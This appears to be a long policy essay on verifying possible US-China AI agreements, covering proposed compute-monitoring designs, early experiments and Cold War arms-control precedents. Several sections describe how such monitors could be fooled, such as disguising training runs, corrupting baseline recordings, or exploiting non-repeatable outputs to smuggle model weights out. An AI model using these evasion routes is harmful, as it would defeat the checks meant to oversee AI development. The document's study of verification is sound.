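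The November round was due on the 17th, but it is unclear whether it took place or produced anything. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding goes further, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

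None of this involves verification. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan observed that the dialogue and the incident channel had no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. The governments have not announced a way to check the Shenzhen understanding either, and doing so would be difficult. An inspector might see an officer approve a strike during a demonstration, but could not easily confirm that the same software would wait for approval in a war.

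The incident channel resembles New START's notifications without its inspections. If China reported three incidents in a year and the United States reported none, China could not tell whether the United States had avoided incidents or hidden them. Neither side could tell whether the other had broken its promise to report, so neither could use reciprocity to enforce that promise.

Supporters can reply that regular contact has to start somewhere. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly. Lonergan compares the new arrangements to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made each side's behaviour easier to understand. The 1986 Stockholm agreement on military activities in Europe was part of that tradition and included inspections. By contrast, the United States and China have so far agreed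 only to talk about AI and to warn each other, which requires little of them and reveals almost nothing.

### Contributions in kind

In big science projects such as ITER and the International Space Station, partners mostly contribute parts or services, and their shares need not be equal. The European Union contributes far more to ITER than China or the United States does, but all of them can use the results. This is closer to Keohane's diffuse reciprocity, in which members owe something to a common project but don't match each delivery against another.

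The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody can easily punish a member that falls short. The US Congress refused nearly all of the planned 2008 funding for ITER. The other members could have withheld their own components, but that would only have delayed the reactor they were paying for. Russia's partners in ITER and the space station faced the same difficulty after 2022.

Mutual inspections are easier to scale back proportionately than work on a shared machine. A government can cancel one visit, withhold one kind of data, and restore both later without wrecking the project. If the rival responds in kind, the government loses its view of the other side, and one side may lose much more than the other. When New START's inspections ended, the United States lost its best way of counting warheads in a secretive country, while Russia could still learn a lot from American budgets, congressional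 hearings and newspapers. China would have a similar advantage if inspections under an AI agreement broke down.

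## Whether AI can be checked without giving secrets away

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal cannot survive if inspectors learn too much, and equal inspection rights do not solve that problem. How close an AI agreement would come to this limit depends partly on the technology and partly on how the two sides do the checking.

### Missile silos and fermenters

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features matter. The first is *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Monitors have to see more to catch a violation when distinguishability is low. The second is *integration*, or how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. If a technology is highly integrated,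 an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others.

In the 1970s, missile silos were easy to tell apart from civilian launch sites. American and Soviet civilian rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while the armed forces kept missiles in underground silos on isolated ranges. Visiting a silo also reveals little about the rest of the economy, because long-range rockets have few uses besides launching spacecraft and carrying warheads.

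Biotechnology is hard to check, and inspections could expose trade secrets. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley points out, and the factory around it may use valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification. Talks on adding one failed amid disputes over commercial confidentiality, research into defences against biological weapons, and export controls. Daley regards these as ordinary political disputes that the nature of the technology made harder to settle.

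Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies in this way. Almost none of those that were both widely used and hard to tell apart from their civilian versions, such as drones and cyber weapons, had led to an arms control agreement. They later placed AI in this "dead zone". Agreements were more common for technologies with only one of the two problems. Ships and aircraft are widely used in commerce, but the military ones are easy to recognise, so states could limit them with little or no access for inspectors. Peaceful nuclear work is hard to tell from military work, but few industries use nuclear technology, and states have accepted intensive inspections of it.

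A large computing cluster is easy to recognise because it needs thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of power and heavy cooling. It is much harder to tell what the cluster is used for. Military and civilian models come from the same chips and similar methods, and an operator can switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software. Few technologies can be converted this quickly, and Vaynman and Volpe count speed of conversion as part of distinguishability.

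An agreement can make checking easier by requiring states to declare every large training run, whatever its purpose. A monitor then only has to tell large training runs from the other work a cluster does, and does not have to tell military runs from civilian ones.

Integration is harder to avoid because civilian and military users may share a cluster, but it is partly a matter of choice. *Verification for International AI Governance* advises governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections expose less. A government could do this now, without a rival's agreement. This would bring AI closer to the nuclear case, in which inspectors have a hard question to answer but work near few unrelated secrets.

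### What an inspector would want to see

A monitor might ask for several kinds of evidence to check that a declared training run stayed below a threshold. The table shows what each kind could reveal, drawing on Daley's account.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Whether the site could do more than its owner declared | How much computing power the state could mobilise in a crisis |
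| Connections between chips | Whether they could work together on one large run | Bottlenecks, and how the laboratory organises training |
| Power use over time | Whether the chips are busier than the declared work requires | The pace of experiments, and how often equipment fails |
| Network traffic | Whether the site is doing undeclared work | Customers' data, and which military or intelligence bodies use the site |
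| The training program and data | Whether the run is what its owner declared | The design of the model |

The evidence that is easiest to share is also the least informative. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost at once. But a chip count shows only what a data centre could do. The program and data that would show what it actually did are what a laboratory most wants to protect.

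### One declared workload, from start to finish

Designers of AI verification try to protect secrets by letting a machine examine them and release only an agreed answer. Arms control specialists call such equipment an information barrier. The neutron detector used to distinguish SS-20 missiles from SS-25s worked on a similar principle, and scientists from different countries have since jointly developed detectors for warheads.

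*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft for MIRI, describes a complete system of this kind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one part in more detail, a gateway device that all of a data centre's traffic must pass through.

Suppose a Chinese company declares that a data centre runs only one approved model, which answers customers' questions. American verifiers want to be sure the data centre is not also running or training something else. The check would go roughly as follows.

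1. **Recording.** The gateway computes a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each batch of data that enters or leaves. The Americans receive the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
2. **Cleaning.** The gateway also standardises the timing and technical labels of the traffic, so that neither side can hide messages in them. Some labels have to be random. Each side supplies a random number and commits to it before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
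3. **Challenge.** Later, the Americans pick some of the hashes at random. The company has to produce the data behind them, which must match the hashes.
4. **Re-running.** The data go into a sealed cluster with no outside connection except a controlled exit for results. Each side repeats the computation on its own machines, and the two compare results. If the approved model really produced those answers, it should produce them again.
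5. **Answer.** A short message in an agreed format leaves the cluster, for example that the sample matched the declaration. The company sees a copy of everything that goes out.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If only one record in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. This weakness against rare violations may be acceptable for an agreement about large training runs, which keep thousands of chips busy for months, but not for one that forbids a single dangerous use.

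The designs differ over where the re-running should happen. *Verification for International AI Governance* puts it in a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard. In Cankaya's draft, confidential data never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. A neutral centre makes it harder for the inspected state to interfere, but that state has to send its confidential data there.

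Either version requires a cluster that both sides believe is secure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more encouraging, concluding that proven technology, including one-way data links, is enough to build data centres that protect AI models from the most capable states. But a verification cluster is harder to secure than such a centre, because it has to protect two rivals from each other while both have equipment inside, rather than keep outsiders away from one owner's secrets.

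Another problem is that re-running a large model does not always give exactly the same output, because rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how the machine groups requests. Checkers must therefore tolerate small mismatches, which a dishonest operator could use to smuggle information out. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is software that makes results exactly repeatable, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for a large commercial model in April 2026.

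Checking how an AI is trained would be harder than checking how it answers questions, because most training traffic stays inside the data centre. A gateway at the boundary cannot stop a hidden training run, but it can make the trained model difficult to take out. Cankaya estimated in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026) that monitoring the boundary would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre, but expected that monitoring the traffic inside would have to be introduced in phases.

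None of this equipment can find a data centre that nobody has declared. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. This would show how many chips each country has, but not how it uses them.

### Why neither side may trust the other's chips

It would be simpler to use the AI chips themselves for verification. Recent Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator and can confirm which program ran. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it for state secrets. Its designers did not build it to withstand attacks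 by the United States or China.

If a state accepted a rival's chip, the chip might falsely report what the rival had run on it, or leak secrets of the state using it. Inspection cannot rule out either risk. *Verification for International AI Governance* explains that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available safeguards from design to production and finds that no single one gives enough protection. A flaw may come from a component the designer bought from someone else, an almost invisible change during manufacture, or a swap during packaging. A software update cannot remove such a flaw, so the chip has to be replaced.

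One solution is to use simpler chips for verification. A device that computes hashes does not need the newest technology, so the two sides could make it together on an older production line that both understand.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid shared chips by sending each signal as light through a glass splitter, which gives both sides an identical copy and contains no electronics to tamper with. Each side processes its copy on chips it trusts. If the American device tried to send anything except hashes, the Chinese company would see it.

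Verification would then rely less on chips and more on guards. Cankaya's draft assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, the equipment they touch, the cables, and stray radio signals and sound. People would also inspect randomly chosen components. The inspected state would reveal less about its models but more about its building, which matters if its rival has considered sabotage.

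### How soon could it work?

*Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. It also assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may cover even that work.

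On those assumptions, states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. Devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years, because factories would first have to produce enough new chips to matter. Rules on AI in weapons, however, would remain difficult to verify even after five years of effort.

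*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reaches a similar conclusion from a literature review and 18 interviews with specialists. It proposes six largely independent layers of checking: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work. States could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

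Several weak layers of verification can be strong in combination. If each of the six had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and they really were independent, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 88 per cent. But each added layer also increases the risk of exposing secrets. An employee with a protected channel to foreign inspectors could use it to report a hidden training run or to describe the model's design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that checking could leak sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power, and recommends limiting it to projects that use thousands of advanced chips.

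Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that governments could verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for missing technology. But relying on inspectors puts more secrets at risk. An agreement signed next year would have to rely on people walking through data centres, while one signed in five years might need little more than hashes and short answers.

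The estimates of a few years also depend on an effort that has hardly begun. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people met to plan a first working system. The participants mostly agreed on what to build, but thought the field was tiny and short of money and skilled people. They also found almost nobody in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties.

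### What experiments had shown by late 2026

The gateway exists only as a design and a slow software simulation, though two engineering groups have built prototypes of simpler network taps. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Researchers have got further with methods that don't inspect the content of the work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip, recorded 23.4 hours of current, and fitted a statistical model to permitted work alone, with no examples of training. This monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

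The method is harder to fool because it learns only from permitted work. Two earlier tests in 2026 used software that had learned from labelled examples of AI training. The software was 97 to 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions, but in one test it caught only 43 per cent of the training that was disguised in a way it had not seen before.

Kimpson's method has a different weakness, because it depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Verifiers can expose some but not all of these failures by running known training and checking whether the monitor detects it. The test of the method was also limited to one chip, a very small model, and an operator who did not adapt to the monitor.

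Monitoring more chips could make verification harder or easier. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 had its own monitor with the same rate of false alarms, verifiers would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could not investigate them all, and trying to would expose many secrets. But a large training run would set off thousands of monitors together, so verifiers might safely ignore isolated alarms.

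A cruder method limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. During training, the groups constantly exchange updates to the model, but a group answering questions needs little from the others. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports about 100,000 times as much traffic between the two halves of a four-chip test cluster during training as during ordinary use. A limit of one megabyte per second separated training from permitted use, even when that use was generating images or video. The limit also withstood a training method designed to communicate less, but further progress in such methods is the main threat to this approach.

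With a traffic limit, the inspector needs to know only whether traffic stayed under it, so the check reveals very little else. But it also leaves the inspector less certain about what the chips are doing. The inspector can tell that a cluster is probably not training a large model, but not which model it is running or for whom.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, writing in August 2026, doubts that better technology will solve the problem, because the analysis that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments and, when combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records, when its next model is due. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival with better AI could learn from the same data in ten years.

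Daley thinks this can set off a feedback loop. A state that fears such analysis provides less data, so its rival is less certain that the state is complying. The rival's sceptics point to the uncertainty and demand more access, which confirms the first state's fears, so a better monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

How well this argument applies depends on where the readings are analysed. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 readings a second, or roughly 35 gigabytes a day for one chip. If a verifier took those readings home, future software might well find things in them that nobody can see now. But if a sealed device at the site analysed the readings, deleted them and reported only alarms, the verifier would have little to re-examine later.

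The sealed cluster is similar. If verifiers made 3,200 challenges a day and received a yes or no to each, the answers would total at most 400 bytes a day, less than a short paragraph of text. Better AI inside the cluster would improve detection without lengthening the answers, so in this case a stronger monitor should make agreement easier. The hashes would also reveal little, especially if the gateway issued them at a fixed rate however busy the data centre was.

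Even so, a single yes-or-no answer can be valuable if the question is whether a building is used for military work. The inspected state will therefore want to approve every question. But as Harack notes, the verifier may need to keep some of its tests secret, either because they contain dangerous knowledge or because the inspected state could prepare for them. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests developing ways to prove that a secret test does only what its owner says, though it accepts that such proofs may never be perfect.

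Disputes can also expose secrets. Cankaya points out that a failed match could mean cheating, a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. If one check in 10,000 failed without any cheating, a data centre running 3,200 checks a day would have a false alarm about every three days. Investigating each one would expose more, so reliable equipment protects secrets as well as improving detection.

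Daley proposes "filterability", which is close to what the designers are attempting. The answer about compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but whether a whole system could do this against a major power "remains conjecture".

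The objection is therefore strongest against agreements that require handing over raw data, and weaker against those that keep the data sealed at the site. No design can stop a rival from combining what it learns through verification with what its satellites and spies collect, though much of that collection would happen even without an agreement.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the flaws do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which use different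 mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

The companies have not named the affected methods, so the consequences for AI verification are partly guesswork. Hashes are probably safe. NIST's post-quantum standards use hash functions, and one of its signature standards depends on them almost entirely. If those standards are sound, the same hash functions should still make later changes to a data centre's records detectable.

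Digital signatures, which identify the device that produced a record, may be more vulnerable. Someone who could forge them could invent records that appear to come from the other side's equipment. Switching to a new signature method should be fairly easy in a separate monitoring device, but could be much harder in AI chips with the old method built into the hardware. This is another reason to keep verification equipment outside the chips.

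Encryption carries a long-term risk, because a rival can copy encrypted data today and read them when it finds a weakness. Any scheme that sends encrypted secrets to another site protects them only if the encryption holds for as long as the secrets matter. Cankaya's rule that confidential data never leave the building avoids this risk.

The companies that made the discovery told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. This is a sensible way to protect the public, but it gives Chinese negotiators reason to suspect that the US government knows of flaws that theirs does not. American negotiators cannot rule out that China knows of flaws unknown to them, since the companies warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. A cryptographic guarantee that appears to protect both sides equally might therefore protect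 only one.

The designs that depend most on mathematics are the most vulnerable to newly discovered flaws in algorithms. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, might one day replace the sealed cluster. Cankaya keeps them as an alternative for when the technology matures, and relies for now on separate machines, glass splitters and guards. A flaw in an algorithm cannot defeat a guard or a splitter, but guards have to stand inside the other side's data centre.

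## Building a verifier together or checking each other separately

Rivals who want to monitor data centres have to decide who should build and run the equipment. They can build one instrument together and both rely on it, much as ITER's members will share one reactor. Each side can instead check the other with its own people and tools, as under New START. Or they can hand the task to a third party, such as the IAEA.

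Rivals have developed verification methods together despite high stakes, even in the worst years of the Cold War. But high stakes have made governments much less willing to rely on a finished instrument that they cannot check themselves. A third party can help, but only if each government believes that the other has not gained control of it.

### Seismologists prepare for a test ban

In 1958 scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect secret nuclear tests. The British delegation proposed a network of up to 170 listening posts on land, but nobody built it. The network would have recognised 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. Soviet scientists expected about 20 of these unrecognised events a year and American scientists about 100, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history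 by an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work.

Experts kept meeting until 1973 but achieved little. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a working system and that the experts needed a permanent group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts. Its task was to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links between them, and the centres that would analyse their data. American and Soviet scientists took part, and a United Nations report later listed China among the countries whose experts had presented research. The group could adopt a procedure only if every member agreed.

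The group limited what each country had to hand over. Stations would routinely send a short description of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Other countries could then ask for the full recording of any event that interested them. The group tested this worldwide in 1984 and 1991, mainly using natural earthquakes, so rivals could rehearse the whole procedure without exploding a bomb or revealing a military secret.

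This may be why the work continued when other talks broke down. The group met in February 1980, less than two months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and held its first worldwide test the year after the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe.

The group changed how it analysed its data as the rivalry faded. In the first two tests, up to four centres (in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia) processed the results, so neither superpower had to accept the other's analysis. For the third test, which began in 1995, more than 50 countries relied on a single centre in Arlington and sent scientists to help run it. Console describes how the centre's software then moved to Vienna, where the organisation preparing for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still collects the data.

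Twenty years of preparation did not bring about the treaty, which governments agreed on only after the Cold War and which has still not entered into force. But when they wanted a ban, they had a tested monitoring system to write into it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds a similar pattern elsewhere in nuclear verification, where the strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones.

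AI researchers from rival states could start the same way if they had something harmless to practise on. In place of earthquakes, they could reasonably use a training run for a model that its developer plans to publish anyway.

### Two explosions in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither superpower had ratified it by the 1980s. The Reagan administration argued that distant seismometers could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough. It wanted to use CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

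At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try out their methods together, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). In this Joint Verification Experiment, each country would explode one bomb at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured the explosion. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* explains that each team brought its own equipment to both sites so that the governments could compare methods and agree on rules for verifying the treaty.

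The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. That day, the White House announced that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library). Nobody could have analysed the Semipalatinsk results thoroughly by then.

Using measurements of the same explosion from distant seismic stations, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, put its size at 113 kilotons. Supporters of seismic methods thought such estimates could be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3 at a well-understood site, which would put the true size between 87 and 147 kilotons, just inside the limit. Distant instruments might therefore have been good enough, which suggests that Washington insisted on CORRTEX partly because of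 a political judgment about how much doubt to accept.

The experiment did what the governments wanted. They agreed on verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so American teams never used CORRTEX on a Soviet explosion under the treaty.

Both sides knew that the visits made spying possible. Troy Wade, who negotiated for the United States, recalled that both delegations included intelligence agents and that the Soviet visitors caused tension among workers in Nevada (Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, *Interview with Troy Wade*, 2004). Another participant remembered that "both sides developed a level of trust in each other" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). People who worked on a successful project tend to remember it warmly, but the visits did continue despite the spies.

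The two countries planned this experiment together, but neither had to trust the other's instruments. In this respect it resembled the British mission to measure the Soviet tokamak. The experiment is good evidence that rivals can test verification methods jointly when the stakes are high, but we can infer little from it about whether they would share one device.

Scientists also ran joint projects outside the official negotiations. The American physicist Thomas Cochran and Evgeny Velikhov, who had taken the idea of a fusion project to Gorbachev, led one on seismic monitoring and another in the Black Sea. According to Columbia University, the Black Sea Experiment examined whether radiation detectors could help verify limits on nuclear weapons aboard ships. These detectors pose a harder problem than seismometers because the radiation that reveals a warhead also contains information about its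 design.

### A plutonium detector for two rivals

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had plutonium from nuclear weapons that they no longer needed. In 1996, they and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to examine how the agency could verify material released from military programmes (Shea, 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). Some of this plutonium was still in forms whose properties were secret. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* explains that the IAEA's usual instruments were reliable but would have shown inspectors classified information. A leak could also have violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons.

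The partners therefore designed AVNG, a detector with an information barrier. The host would place a sealed container inside it, and the machine would carry out four steps listed by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA (2016).

1. A gamma-ray detector looks for the particular energies that plutonium gives off.
2. The machine uses the gamma rays to compare the amounts of two forms of plutonium, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Weapons need material that is mostly plutonium-239.
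3. A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 releases them in small bursts, and the pattern of bursts shows how much of it is present.
4. The machine combines this amount with the ratio from step 2 to calculate the total mass of plutonium.

Suppose the neutron detector finds 120 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show 6 grams of it for every 100 grams of plutonium-239. The container must then hold 2,000 grams of plutonium-239 and 2,120 grams of plutonium in total, so 94 per cent of the plutonium is plutonium-239. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* gives 93 per cent as the level for weapon-grade material. If the partners had agreed on a minimum mass of 1.5 kilograms, the inspector would learn that the container held at least that much weapon-grade plutonium, but the exact figures would stay inside the machine.

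No other verification project between these rivals came as close to building one instrument together. According to Smith's *AVNG*, all three partners worked on the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, built and demonstrated it. The work took much diplomacy as well as engineering. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 meetings and other joint events over six years.

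The initiative ended in 2002, before the detector was ready. Scientists carried on and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but no inspector has used it under a treaty. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the failure to lost political momentum and to unsettled questions about how inspectors could be sure of the equipment and what would count as giving up the plutonium irreversibly.

Politics was probably the larger obstacle. If the equipment had been the main problem, the 2009 demonstration should have revived some interest in an agreement, although it left some doubts about the machine unresolved. The two governments also had little to gain. Each still had thousands of warheads, so neither had much reason to fear the other's spare plutonium. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the initiative combined high exposure with a small gain from a deal. The low stakes made a jointly built verifier harder to put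 into use.

### The double demand

The host must be sure that such a detector leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that its reports are true. Luke writes in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that designing a measurement system for a nuclear facility is challenging, and that the different requirements of two potentially adversarial parties complicate it further.

A detector that satisfies one party tends to worry the other. If the host builds it, the inspector may fear a hidden switch that makes it approve an empty container. If the inspector builds it, the host may fear a hidden memory that records the shape of a warhead part. The inspector would most like to take the detector apart after it has measured a real part, but by then the host will not want it to leave the building because it might still contain secrets.

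Testing the machine beforehand does not remove the doubt, because inspectors can calibrate it only with unclassified material, which may be quite unlike the objects they need to check. A machine with a hidden switch that responded only to the real objects would pass every test.

One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home. If the host has tampered with one of ten machines, an inspector who uses one and dismantles the other nine has a 90 per cent chance of finding the altered one. But if the host has tampered with all ten in the same way, choosing at random doesn't help, and the inspector has to recognise the tampering when taking a machine apart, which is much easier with simple electronics than with an advanced chip.

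Britain and Norway practised these procedures from 2007 to 2015 to learn how a country without nuclear weapons could confirm, with the owner's cooperation, that a nuclear power had dismantled a warhead. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power, and used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. This let scientists from both countries work on a common information barrier without going near a real weapon. The United States and Sweden joined them in further exercises from 2015 to 2019, according to Mayhew and colleagues.

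The exercises were useful training in how to escort inspectors and handle equipment, but the participants were friends, and a mistake would have done them very little harm. None had a strong motive to hide a switch in the detector.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through one agency

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were rivals with military governments and secret programmes to enrich uranium. Both returned to civilian rule, and from 1987 their presidents visited each other's most sensitive nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check that all their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use.

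ABACC combines a shared institution with mutual inspection. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants and vice versa, but all of them work for the agency and follow common procedures. The IAEA also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions, so outsiders do not have to rely on two neighbours vouching for each other.

The agency has lasted for 35 years, which is strong evidence that a jointly run inspectorate can work but weaker evidence that rivals could create one during an arms race. Neither country had built a bomb, and their relations had improved a great deal before they signed the agreement. They also shared an interest in reassuring other countries without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both regarded as unfair at the time.

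Even under these conditions, Brazil hid its enrichment machines behind panels, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA about how much inspectors could see. The two sides found a compromise that let inspectors account for the uranium without a full view of the machines.

### UN inspectors in Iraq

A neutral inspectorate could in theory remove the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could give inspectors full access if they told other governments only whether the state was obeying the rules. But those governments may fear that biased inspectors will conceal evidence of cheating, and the inspected state may fear that its enemy has infiltrated the inspectorate.

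Iraq's fear of infiltration was justified. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The CIA infiltrated UNSCOM's teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

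UNSCOM was vulnerable partly because it depended on governments for staff, surveillance flights and intelligence. In 1999 the UN replaced it with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. This made the inspectors more independent, but any neutral body still needs outside information to find hidden sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that even the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies. Inspectors who refused such help could miss hidden programmes, as Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

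A neutral body for AI would have the same difficulty, and it would also struggle to hire. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Many of the people with the right skills also work for the companies the body would inspect.

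International bodies do have some advantages. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful protector. Automatic inspections would be especially useful in an agreement with many members.

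An agreement between only the United States and China could give a neutral body a smaller role. The body could store spare copies of the monitoring equipment, choose which copies the inspectors take apart, and keep both sides' sealed records. A spy inside it might help one side cheat, but would not gain access to the other side's models.

### Which AI research rivals could share

The historical cases suggest starting with research rather than a finished device. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines four areas of research to find which would be least risky to share. It considers whether joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let a partner plant a hidden flaw.

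| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They mostly confirm claims that one side has already made | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| Common protocols, such as rules for reporting accidents | They mostly write down what both sides know | Governments may shape the rules to suit their own industries |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Researchers in both countries could run the same experiments | The same resources could help build more powerful models |
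| Tests of what models can do | Each country could interpret the other's results | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities could also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Verification is easier to cooperate on because confirming a fact usually reveals less than discovering it. For example, finding out what data a laboratory used to train a model could reveal valuable methods, but checking that it used a dataset both sides already know about reveals much less. Likewise, a technique for confirming how much computing power a training run used would probably not help anyone build a better model.

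One exception is that engineers may need detailed knowledge of a rival's chips to build a monitoring device into them, although devices outside the chips would not require that knowledge.

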